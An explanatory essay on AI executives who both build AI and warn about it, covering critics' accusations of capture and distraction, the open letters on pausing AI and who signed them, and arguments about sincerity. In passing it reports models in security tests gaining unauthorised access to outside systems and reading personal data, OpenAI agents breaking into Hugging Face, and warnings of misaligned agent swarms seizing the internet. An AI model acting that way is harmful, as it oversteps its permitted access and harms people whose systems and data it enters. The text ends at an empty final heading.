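# How building AI while warning about it shapes which risks get emphasised

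## Who both builds AI and warns about it, and what are they accused of?

Several leaders of major artificial intelligence companies warn in public that AI could cause enormous damage, even human extinction. A firm or a person has a dual role when it develops or sells AI while publicly warning of its risks. The role is most conspicuous among the frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Critics say that companies in this position talk about distant catastrophes, or about what competitors might do, which draws attention away from the harm their own products cause. The companies' leaders reply that they are sincerely worried and that the technology is safer with careful people building it.

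Four executives come up most often in this argument. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2023 he told a congressional hearing that generative AI could go "quite wrong", which Scientific American later cited as an early hint of apocalyptic danger. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI will destroy humanity. Elon Musk heads xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. In March 2023 he joined a call for a moratorium on new language models. Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

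On 12 September 2026 all four took the same side within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). That morning Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies should slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Hassabis called the direction correct. The essay contains an unusually specific warning that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta is a useful comparison because it is a frontier AI company whose chief executive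 sells AI without giving the same warnings.

Anthropic warned about the AI it builds in the prospectus for its first sale of shares, published in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a sufficiently bad accident. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, noted that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then read an individual's personal information. Every company that goes public has to list its risks, and lawyers have reason to make the list long,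 so the prospectus is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. It does show that the company will describe dangers from its own products to potential investors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why he is building a technology he fears. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers, and competitors copy its practices to keep up. He adds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He also points out that he was working on AI risk in 2016, well before Anthropic existed.

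### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk is the danger of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is the danger of any mass harm, such as an AI-aided pandemic or cyberattack, and includes existential risk. Present harm is damage that deployed AI is already doing, or that people credibly allege it is doing, such as biased decisions, fraud or injury to users.

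Self-regulation means rules that an industry writes and enforces for itself. Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry bends rules or regulators toward its own interest and away from the public's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for their 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They use the term "capture" only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. Lobbying that leads to a good law therefore doesn't count, and neither does lobbying that fails. Most of the interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI amounted to capture at the time, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

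### AlgorithmWatch's accusation

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the accusation in its strong form. Nicolas Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. He starts with the tobacco industry. In 1953, its executives responded to evidence about smoking by asking for more research, a tactic that other industries then copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have replaced this appeal to doubt with an appeal to future danger. In his account, they say that their tools might one day wipe out civilisation, which makes today's problems look small and makes the builders look like the only people able to control what they have built. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes.

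Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 listed AI risks without mentioning societal collapse. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives called for their moratorium, which none of them observed. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of a second open letter, from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He writes that some months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He sees a precedent in Musk's 2013 plan for a "hyperloop", a capsule transport system that he believes Musk promoted to block a high-speed railway in California.

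The order of events fits this account, but also others. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and officials who had just seen what a chatbot could do might have started worrying about extinction without executives prompting them. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the chief executives agreed on a plan. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

His colleagues Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) had already offered a reason why it would work in AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but argue that a focus on extinction is convenient for business. Profits continue if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Neither outcome costs the company money in the near term, whereas a discrimination claim or a rule on energy use does. This argument is stronger than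 the one from chronology because it identifies an incentive that would affect honest and dishonest executives alike. It applies less well to warnings paired with requests for binding limits on development, since those limits would soon cost the companies money.

Other critics had made parts of the case earlier. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Popular Science that a 2023 statement on extinction was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (*Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*). *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes to Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and the sociologist Shoshana Zuboff the view that talk of a machine takeover diverts attention from the concentration of economic and computing power. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) gives the fullest academic version, describing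 an unusual moral panic in which the industry that sells the feared product also stokes the fear.

### Four claims that need separate tests

The accusation contains four claims: that the warnings distract from present harm, advertise the product, make it easier to introduce rules that shut out competitors, and put the blame on rivals. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim that warnings about extinction distract from present harms assumes that attention is scarce. If it is right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias or fraud than people who have not, and newsrooms, funders and legislatures should be moving time and money from present harms to future ones. Concern about both rising together would count against the claim, as would steady funding and lawmaking on present harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI* describes the disagreement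 in similar terms, with one camp holding that the two concerns compete and the other that they can coexist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the effect on individual readers from the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The distinction matters because an experiment on readers cannot settle how institutions respond.

The advertising claim rests on the idea that a dangerous product must be a powerful one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) looks at system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's training, failures and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but omitted the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the magazine suggests that the resulting awe may be "the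 best advertising money can't buy". If the warnings are advertising, we would expect them to exaggerate what models do unaided, cluster around product launches and fundraising, bring in customers or investors, and stop when they begin to cost the company money. An executive who warned before having anything to sell, or a company that gave up revenue because of a danger it had described, would be evidence against the claim.

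The claim about competitors is the oldest theory of regulatory capture, in which established firms welcome strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to comply. Luccioni and LaCroix apply it to licences, compliance costs and thresholds based on computing power, all of which a large laboratory can handle more easily than a small one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf makes the narrower point that Amodei wants government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. If the claim about competitors is right, companies that warn about AI should be found lobbying for rules that most burden smaller developers and open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Support for laws that exempt small firms and bind only the largest would count against it.

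Lobbying against regulation altogether may well be capture too, which complicates the critics' case. It is a different kind of capture, resulting in weak rules or none, and it is the kind that most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared. Companies have little need to warn of extinction to achieve it. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles for the arguments that accompany capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it. Accusations of capture can also serve an interest. In September 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that refusing would prove their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Refusing would not prove that, because a company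 might sincerely want a limit on how fast all companies develop AI and still decline to slow down alone.

Companies that build AI and warn about it are also accused of shifting blame by focusing their warnings on systems built by competitors, other countries or later entrants. In his essay, for example, Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their current lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a national security risk. If the accusation holds generally, we would expect companies to describe rivals' systems as dangerous more often than their own, and to propose remedies, such as export controls, that mainly restrict others. Frequent and specific warnings about their own models would count against it, as would proposals that restrict the company making them as much as anyone else. The comparison needs some care because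 a rival's system may really be more dangerous.

A critic who holds all four claims at once can count a warning about the company's own model as advertising and a warning about a Chinese model as shifting the blame, so every possible warning confirms the accusation. These two claims conflict, because a company that mostly describes its own products as dangerous may be advertising but is not shifting the blame.

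### A grid for sorting warnings

Most warnings can be sorted by whether the danger is present or future, and by whether it comes from the speaker's own product (own-product risk) or a rival's (rival-held risk). Anthropic and its chief executive have supplied an example of each of the four combinations.

| | Own-product risk | Rival-held risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Present** | Anthropic discloses that four of its models entered real outside systems during tests (Mills) | Amodei describes OpenAI's agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack |
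| **Future** | Anthropic tells investors that its models might come to operate outside its controls (Nolan) | Amodei warns that Chinese projects would overtake American companies that slowed too much |

A warning can fit in more than one cell. The attack in the upper-right cell happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier AI company should act as if this one had been its own. Warnings about "AI" in general belong in both columns because they include the speaker's products without singling them out.

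Events in the top row can also be interpreted in different ways. Amodei acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he cared about it as a sign of what a more capable swarm could do. Luccioni and LaCroix see the same event as an ordinary failure of corporate security, which they say talk of "rogue" agents helped to excuse. A company could therefore fill the upper-left cell with laboratory escapes and never mention a defrauded customer or an injured user, and the critics' complaint would still apply.

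The grid records which dangers a speaker talks about and which the speaker leaves out, but not the speaker's motives. Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but still concludes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes how this can happen without bad faith. It uses the economists' term "Baptist" for a campaigner who wants a restriction for moral reasons while somebody else profits from it. Such campaigners teach lawmakers to see a new subject in a particular way, and other views lose standing. Industry lobbyists then find it easier to shape the resulting rules in their favour.

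Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, distrusts AI executives but agrees with them that the technology is dangerous. In the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she calls the executives self-interested billionaires, rejects self-regulation, and wants Congress to act on both the harm already done and the harm to come.

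## Who signs which warning?

Open letters make it easy to compare the warnings AI executives will sign with those they won't. Four have attracted wide attention since 2023, ranging from a one-sentence statement that a danger exists to a demand for a ban on a whole line of research. If the critics are right, executives who both build AI and warn about it should readily sign letters that place no burden on their company and decline to sign those that would interrupt its work.

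### What each text asks for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute called on all laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter raised propaganda and job losses alongside the loss of human control, and its demands included outside audits, watermarks on AI output and legal liability for harm.

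The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would affect "a very small pool of actors" and would not affect products already on the market. Its staff had written the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Besides Musk, Fortune (2023) named Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, head of the laboratory Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also reported signatures from engineers at DeepMind. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, and the total later reached 31,810.

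The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed two months later. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't call for a law, a test or a pause, so it binds nobody. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Mostaque signed, along with Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. The release also called it crucial to address the harm AI is already doing, which the statement doesn't mention.

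In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system was safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the most prominent signatories. They include Bengio, Russell, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the entrepreneur Richard Branson and the political strategist Steve Bannon. No head of a frontier AI company is among them. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatories soon after the release, and the institute's total has since passed 134,000.

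Nearly all the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, are employees of frontier AI companies. They believe that their employers may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then move faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but would like the option of one later.

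| Text | Request | Who would have to change course | Developers who signed | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models beyond GPT-4 for six months | The few companies able to train such models, at once | Musk, Mostaque, Leahy, some DeepMind engineers | Present and future; mostly rival-held for the company heads who signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Mostaque, Suleyman, many senior staff | Future; own-product and rival-held |
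| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it has scientific and public support | Any company close to building it | No head of a frontier AI company among the leading names | Future; own-product and rival-held |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI later | Nobody yet; the US government would begin the work | Amodei, chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, more than 1,000 other employees | Future; own-product and rival-held |

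The pause letter's place on the grid depends on who is signing. The letter called for a pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. A DeepMind engineer who signed it was warning about work that their own employer might do next. Musk and Mostaque had no comparable model, so they were warning about other companies' work.

Of the four, Pacing the Frontier is the most direct warning about the risks of the signers' own products, since the signers are doing the automating. Some commented on their own employer's role, including Swante Scholz of Google, who worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. Others emphasised risks from outside their companies. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, pointed to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and Alex Zhao of OpenAI considered an arms race with China a much larger threat than competition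 among American laboratories.

None of the four texts is mainly about present harm from the signatories' own products, such as fraud or injury to users. The critics would expect this, although the texts' origins partly explain it. Three came from groups that campaign on catastrophic risk or from staff who share that concern, and the pause letter came from an institute founded to prevent large-scale disasters. Executives might also sign a letter about fraud if someone wrote one and asked them.

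### Who signed Pacing the Frontier?

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July, the day it was released. It had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, took staff numbers for three of the employers from LinkedIn the same day, and Mowshowitz reproduced them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Dividing each company's signatory count in the saved list by its staff number gives its signing rate.

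| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Staff on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no figure | no figure |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no figure | no figure |

Trask's own count, made slightly later, produced almost the same rates (9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9%). The figure for Google is too high because Mowshowitz takes the 10,219 to be the staff of Google DeepMind alone, but the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other parts of a far larger company. Meta employs tens of thousands of people, so its rate must be well below 1%. LinkedIn numbers are also approximate because they depend on what people enter in their profiles.

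Anthropic had about half as many staff as OpenAI but supplied nearly half the names, and its employees were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. Anthropic may attract people who already worry about AI. Or signing may have been easier there, since Amodei and four of his co-founders had signed and the company supported the text. The list doesn't show whether employees signed out of conviction or conformity. Even at Anthropic, nine out of ten employees had not signed on the first day.

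The 62 signatures from Meta are harder to explain as conformity. On the day the statement came out, Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its vice-president of AI research, Dawn Song, signed anyway. The company had also joined an open letter in favour of open-weights models a few days earlier. These employees publicly contradicted their chief executive, so their signatures are better evidence of sincere concern than those of people whose employer agreed with them.

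xAI is missing. No named signatory worked there, and Mowshowitz called the company's absence conspicuous. The remaining 18 signatories came from smaller developers, such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, and from large companies with few signatories, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

The total kept rising after the first day. An archived copy of the statement's website from 29 July showed 1,171 names, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the same day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 on 2 August, 190 more than five days earlier.

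OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would have to pace it, and offered to help the government and other laboratories prepare.

Altman did not sign, although OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety did. He does not seem to have objected to the text. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, he told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Hassabis did not sign either. In a comment on the statement, Stephanie Chan of Google counted him among the leaders who support having the ability to slow down.

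### Do company heads avoid texts that would stop their work?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement, which would change nothing at their companies, but not the pause letter, which would have stopped the training of larger models. Amodei also signed Pacing the Frontier, which asks for tools that might slow his company later, and Altman's company helped write it. So far this pattern fits what the critics would predict.

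Altman refused to sign the pause letter, saying that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the 22-word statement he signed two months later hardly had more. The comparison is a little unfair, because somebody has to obey a moratorium and so it needs a precise boundary. Nobody has to obey a statement of priorities, so it doesn't need one, but that also makes it easy to sign.

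Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote in response to Pacing the Frontier that the companies "could just stop". Like Sacks's challenge, this overlooks the disadvantage of slowing down alone. That disadvantage is a less convincing reason to reject the pause letter, because the letter called for a public and verifiable pause by "all key actors", with governments to enforce it if necessary. An executive could still have doubted that anyone would verify the pause or that Chinese developers would join it. Those doubts call for better mechanisms for verification and coordination, which the signatories of Pacing the Frontier requested three years later.

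OpenAI's position on timing barely changed in those three years. The pause letter quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important for leading developers to limit the growth of their computing power, and replied, "That point is now." In July 2026, when its models were far more capable, OpenAI again placed the need for restraint at some point in the future. A company can hold that view honestly and still put off restraint indefinitely.

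The Superintelligence Statement doesn't quite fit the idea that executives reject only texts that would stop current work. Mowshowitz argued that any reasonable version of the ban would not pause or substantially affect AI development over the next few years. If he was right, the statement threatened the companies' plans more than their present business. Its introduction noted that many leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. The heads of frontier AI companies seem willing to endorse warnings about a danger, or preparations for it, but not a text that would stop them from deciding for themselves whether to continue.

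This rests on three executives and four texts, so one signature more or less would change it. The executives also influence which texts are available to sign. The Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter without negotiating with the laboratories, and their heads did not sign it. OpenAI helped draft Pacing the Frontier and then endorsed it. Mowshowitz thinks the text went about as far as it could without losing important signatories, and that the word "stop" would have put many people off signing. A mild text may therefore reflect what its organisers thought executives would accept rather than the strongest view any of those executives held. Within two months, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had publicly agreed with Amodei's call for an actual slowdown, which went further than anything they had signed together.

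Employees have been less cautious. The DeepMind engineers who signed the pause letter were asking their employer to pause. They had less to lose from a pause than Hassabis did and didn't answer to shareholders or customers, but they worked more directly on the technology.

### Musk and the pause letter

Musk called for an immediate halt to frontier training, which the other company heads would not do, while he was starting a company to compete at the frontier. He founded X.AI on 9 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute dates its letter 22 March, and newspapers reported his signature on 29 March, so he founded the company 13 to 20 days before he signed. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023) puts the gap at several weeks, which is slightly too long. It also reports that by mid-April Musk had bought thousands of powerful processors and hired engineers for an AI project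 at Twitter.

The simplest self-interested explanation is that Musk wanted time to catch up. His two-week-old company had no model near GPT-4, so a six-month limit on anything more powerful would not have interrupted its work. OpenAI would have had to wait while he hired people and installed computers. On this account he fits the pattern after all, because the pause would have stopped his competitors but not him.

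Being behind does not fully explain who signed. Anthropic and Google were also behind GPT-4 in March 2023, and a pause would have given them time to reach it, yet Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. They may have expected to pass GPT-4 within six months, in which case the pause would have held them back too. Or they may have disagreed with the proposal for reasons unrelated to their position in the race. Musk may have believed the letter and started X.AI in case nobody listened, so the dates alone can't show whether his warning was sincere or tactical.

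The contradiction came up again in court three years later, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When his lawyer wanted to introduce testimony about the dangers of AI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" (Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues, Reuters, 2026). She did not allow the testimony, because the trial was not about AI safety.

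Other signatories of the pause letter often had different reasons for signing from those the public assumed. In 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signatories and interviewed those willing to talk. Their paper, *Why They're Worried*, reports that relatively few expected AI to threaten humanity's survival soon. Many were more concerned about how fast large companies were competing, and many doubted that a six-month pause would happen or achieve much. Those who agreed to be interviewed may not be typical of the rest, and opinions may have changed since. Still, the interviews are a reason not to assume that all 31,810 signatories were predicting doom. They also make it more likely that Musk gave up little by signing, since someone who does not expect a pause has little to lose by asking for one.

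### How far can the lists be trusted?

People can sign the same sentence while believing different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI supported Pacing the Frontier because he thinks the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must slow down to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good, but signed because he would prefer a planned slowdown to a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his endorsement as conflicted and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture.

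Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, criticised the statement's phrase "address emerging risks" because readers could take it to mean today's security failures while signatories had human extinction in mind. He compared the statement to one by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought this was deliberate and worth it for the support it gained. The ambiguity makes the list weaker evidence of which risks worry the signatories, because more than a thousand people agreed to a request without necessarily agreeing about the danger behind it.

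Who signs also depends on how organisers find signatories. Before Pacing the Frontier was released, the press learned that it was circulating. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, since far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. An invitation passed between friends and colleagues will reach some teams and miss others, so a high signing rate at one company may be partly due to the organisers knowing more people there.

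Employers can also affect who signs. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could see that their companies supported the statement. An employee elsewhere might reasonably fear the consequences of signing, or work under rules that forbid it. xAI's absence from the list could reflect its employees' opinions, their employer's attitude or the organisers' contacts, and the list gives no evidence for one explanation over the others.

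Nearly a quarter of the Pacing the Frontier signatories withheld their names. Outsiders can see only where they work, and cannot tell whether they are senior researchers with a lot to lose or people with no role in building models. Most of the named signatories are technical staff, but they also include recruiters, account executives and a labour economist, so describing all of them as the people building AI is an exaggeration.

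Organisers have varied in how well they checked signatures. The Center for AI Safety verified its signatories by email or through personal contact. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and people maliciously added fake signatures. The institute later said it had improved its process and that the names at the top were genuine. The letter's 31,810 signatures are therefore weaker evidence than a short list of people whom someone has contacted.

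Job titles on old signatory lists can also mislead. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as professors at the University of California, Berkeley. By July 2026 Dragan was a vice-president at Google and Song a vice-president at Meta, and both signed Pacing the Frontier. They were concerned before they took those jobs, which supports the defenders' claim that such fears are not just company messaging. Their moves also show why academics are harder to use as an independent check on the industry, because some of them later join it.

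Not signing is the weakest evidence, because someone may disagree with a text, find it too mild, dislike the organisers or never receive an invitation. The 190 people who joined Pacing the Frontier between 28 July and 2 August had not signed on the first day, and Altman still had not signed after his company had helped to write the statement.

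## Do the executives mean it, and do the warnings pay?

An executive can sign a warning without believing it, so the open letters don't show whether the fear is real, or whether voicing it is good for business. The fullest case that the executives are sincere is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) by Scott Alexander, an American essayist and psychiatrist who has written about AI risk for many years. He calls the claims about distraction, advertising and shutting out competitors "clearly false".

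He gives three reasons. Experts outside the big companies worry just as much as people inside them. The executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. And a plot to make money this way would be "incredibly dumb".

### Do outside experts worry as much?

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that ran them. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

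The executives are not alone in their fear. Alexander gives no separate figure for researchers inside companies, however, so it is less clear that outsiders worry as much. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is close to the researchers' but covers a broader outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as speaking of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could happen without extinction.

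The 2024 result is also higher than the 2023 one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a probability for extinction or similar disempowerment in 2023. Their median answer was 5%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Opinion may have shifted within a year, but the wording of the question may also explain the difference. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the typical answer in the 2022 survey rose from 5% to 10% when the question specifically mentioned losing control of advanced AI. Alexander doesn't say which version of the question his figure comes from.

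Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that extinction is a serious threat. The objection has some force, because nobody has the data to calculate such a probability and the answers change with the wording. It applies less to the finding that 72% wanted more safety research, because that question was about priorities. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers who answered another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

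Alexander leaves out a result from the 2023 survey that matters more for a dispute about emphasis. Grace's team also asked researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserved. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Many outside experts share the executives' fear of extinction but do not treat it as the main worry.

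The best-known people Alexander cites are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though he has just said that Hinton quit his job at Google. Hinton had worked there for about ten years, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that he resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He is therefore a former insider rather than an independent expert, but his resignation supports Alexander's argument in another way, because if Google had valued such warnings as advertising, its most famous AI researcher would not have needed to leave before giving them.

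Bengio, a professor in Montreal, fits Alexander's description better. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Alexander quotes him as regretting his life's work, but that sounds more like a remark Hinton made to the New York Times that May. Bengio told the BBC he felt "lost". LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Like Zuckerberg, he shows that executives can sell AI without frightening people.

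Some people have risked a lot of money to give warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Their choices are good evidence that people who know the technology well can sincerely fear it, but weaker evidence about the executives, who also know it and stayed.

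### What did the founders say before they had companies?

Alexander traces Amodei's concern back to 27 October 2013, when Amodei talked with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about strategy for preventing an AI catastrophe. The institute later published a 62-page record of the conversation. In 2013 Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and had no job in the technology industry. His part in the conversation shows that he took the possibility of a catastrophe seriously, though not how likely he thought it was.

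In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, two years after he joined the field in the hope of speeding up medical research. He links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he wrote with colleagues while he was at Google. It is mostly about ordinary accidents, and its main example is a cleaning robot. He doesn't mention the 2013 discussion, as he probably would have if he were trying to exaggerate how early he raised the alarm. His concern is at least five years older than Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021.

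Altman wrote in a blog post in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an AI was more likely to be indifferent to people than hostile, and might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal with the resources they needed. When he wrote the post, Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he had a financial interest in technology but no AI laboratory. He and Musk co-founded OpenAI ten months later.

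*An International Agreement* also quotes Musk calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". That quotation doesn't help Alexander's argument, because Musk said it to American state governors in 2017, when he was already co-chairman of OpenAI. A better example for Alexander is from October 2014, when Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. Even then Musk was not a complete outsider, since he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it.

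Alexander is right that the fears are older than Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies' profits cannot have created them. But he overstates the similarity when he calls the early statements "the exact same warnings". Amodei now wants a slowdown that he says made "little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. A belief held since 2013 also doesn't explain why someone voices it more loudly in one month than in another.

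### How can sincere people give a skewed picture?

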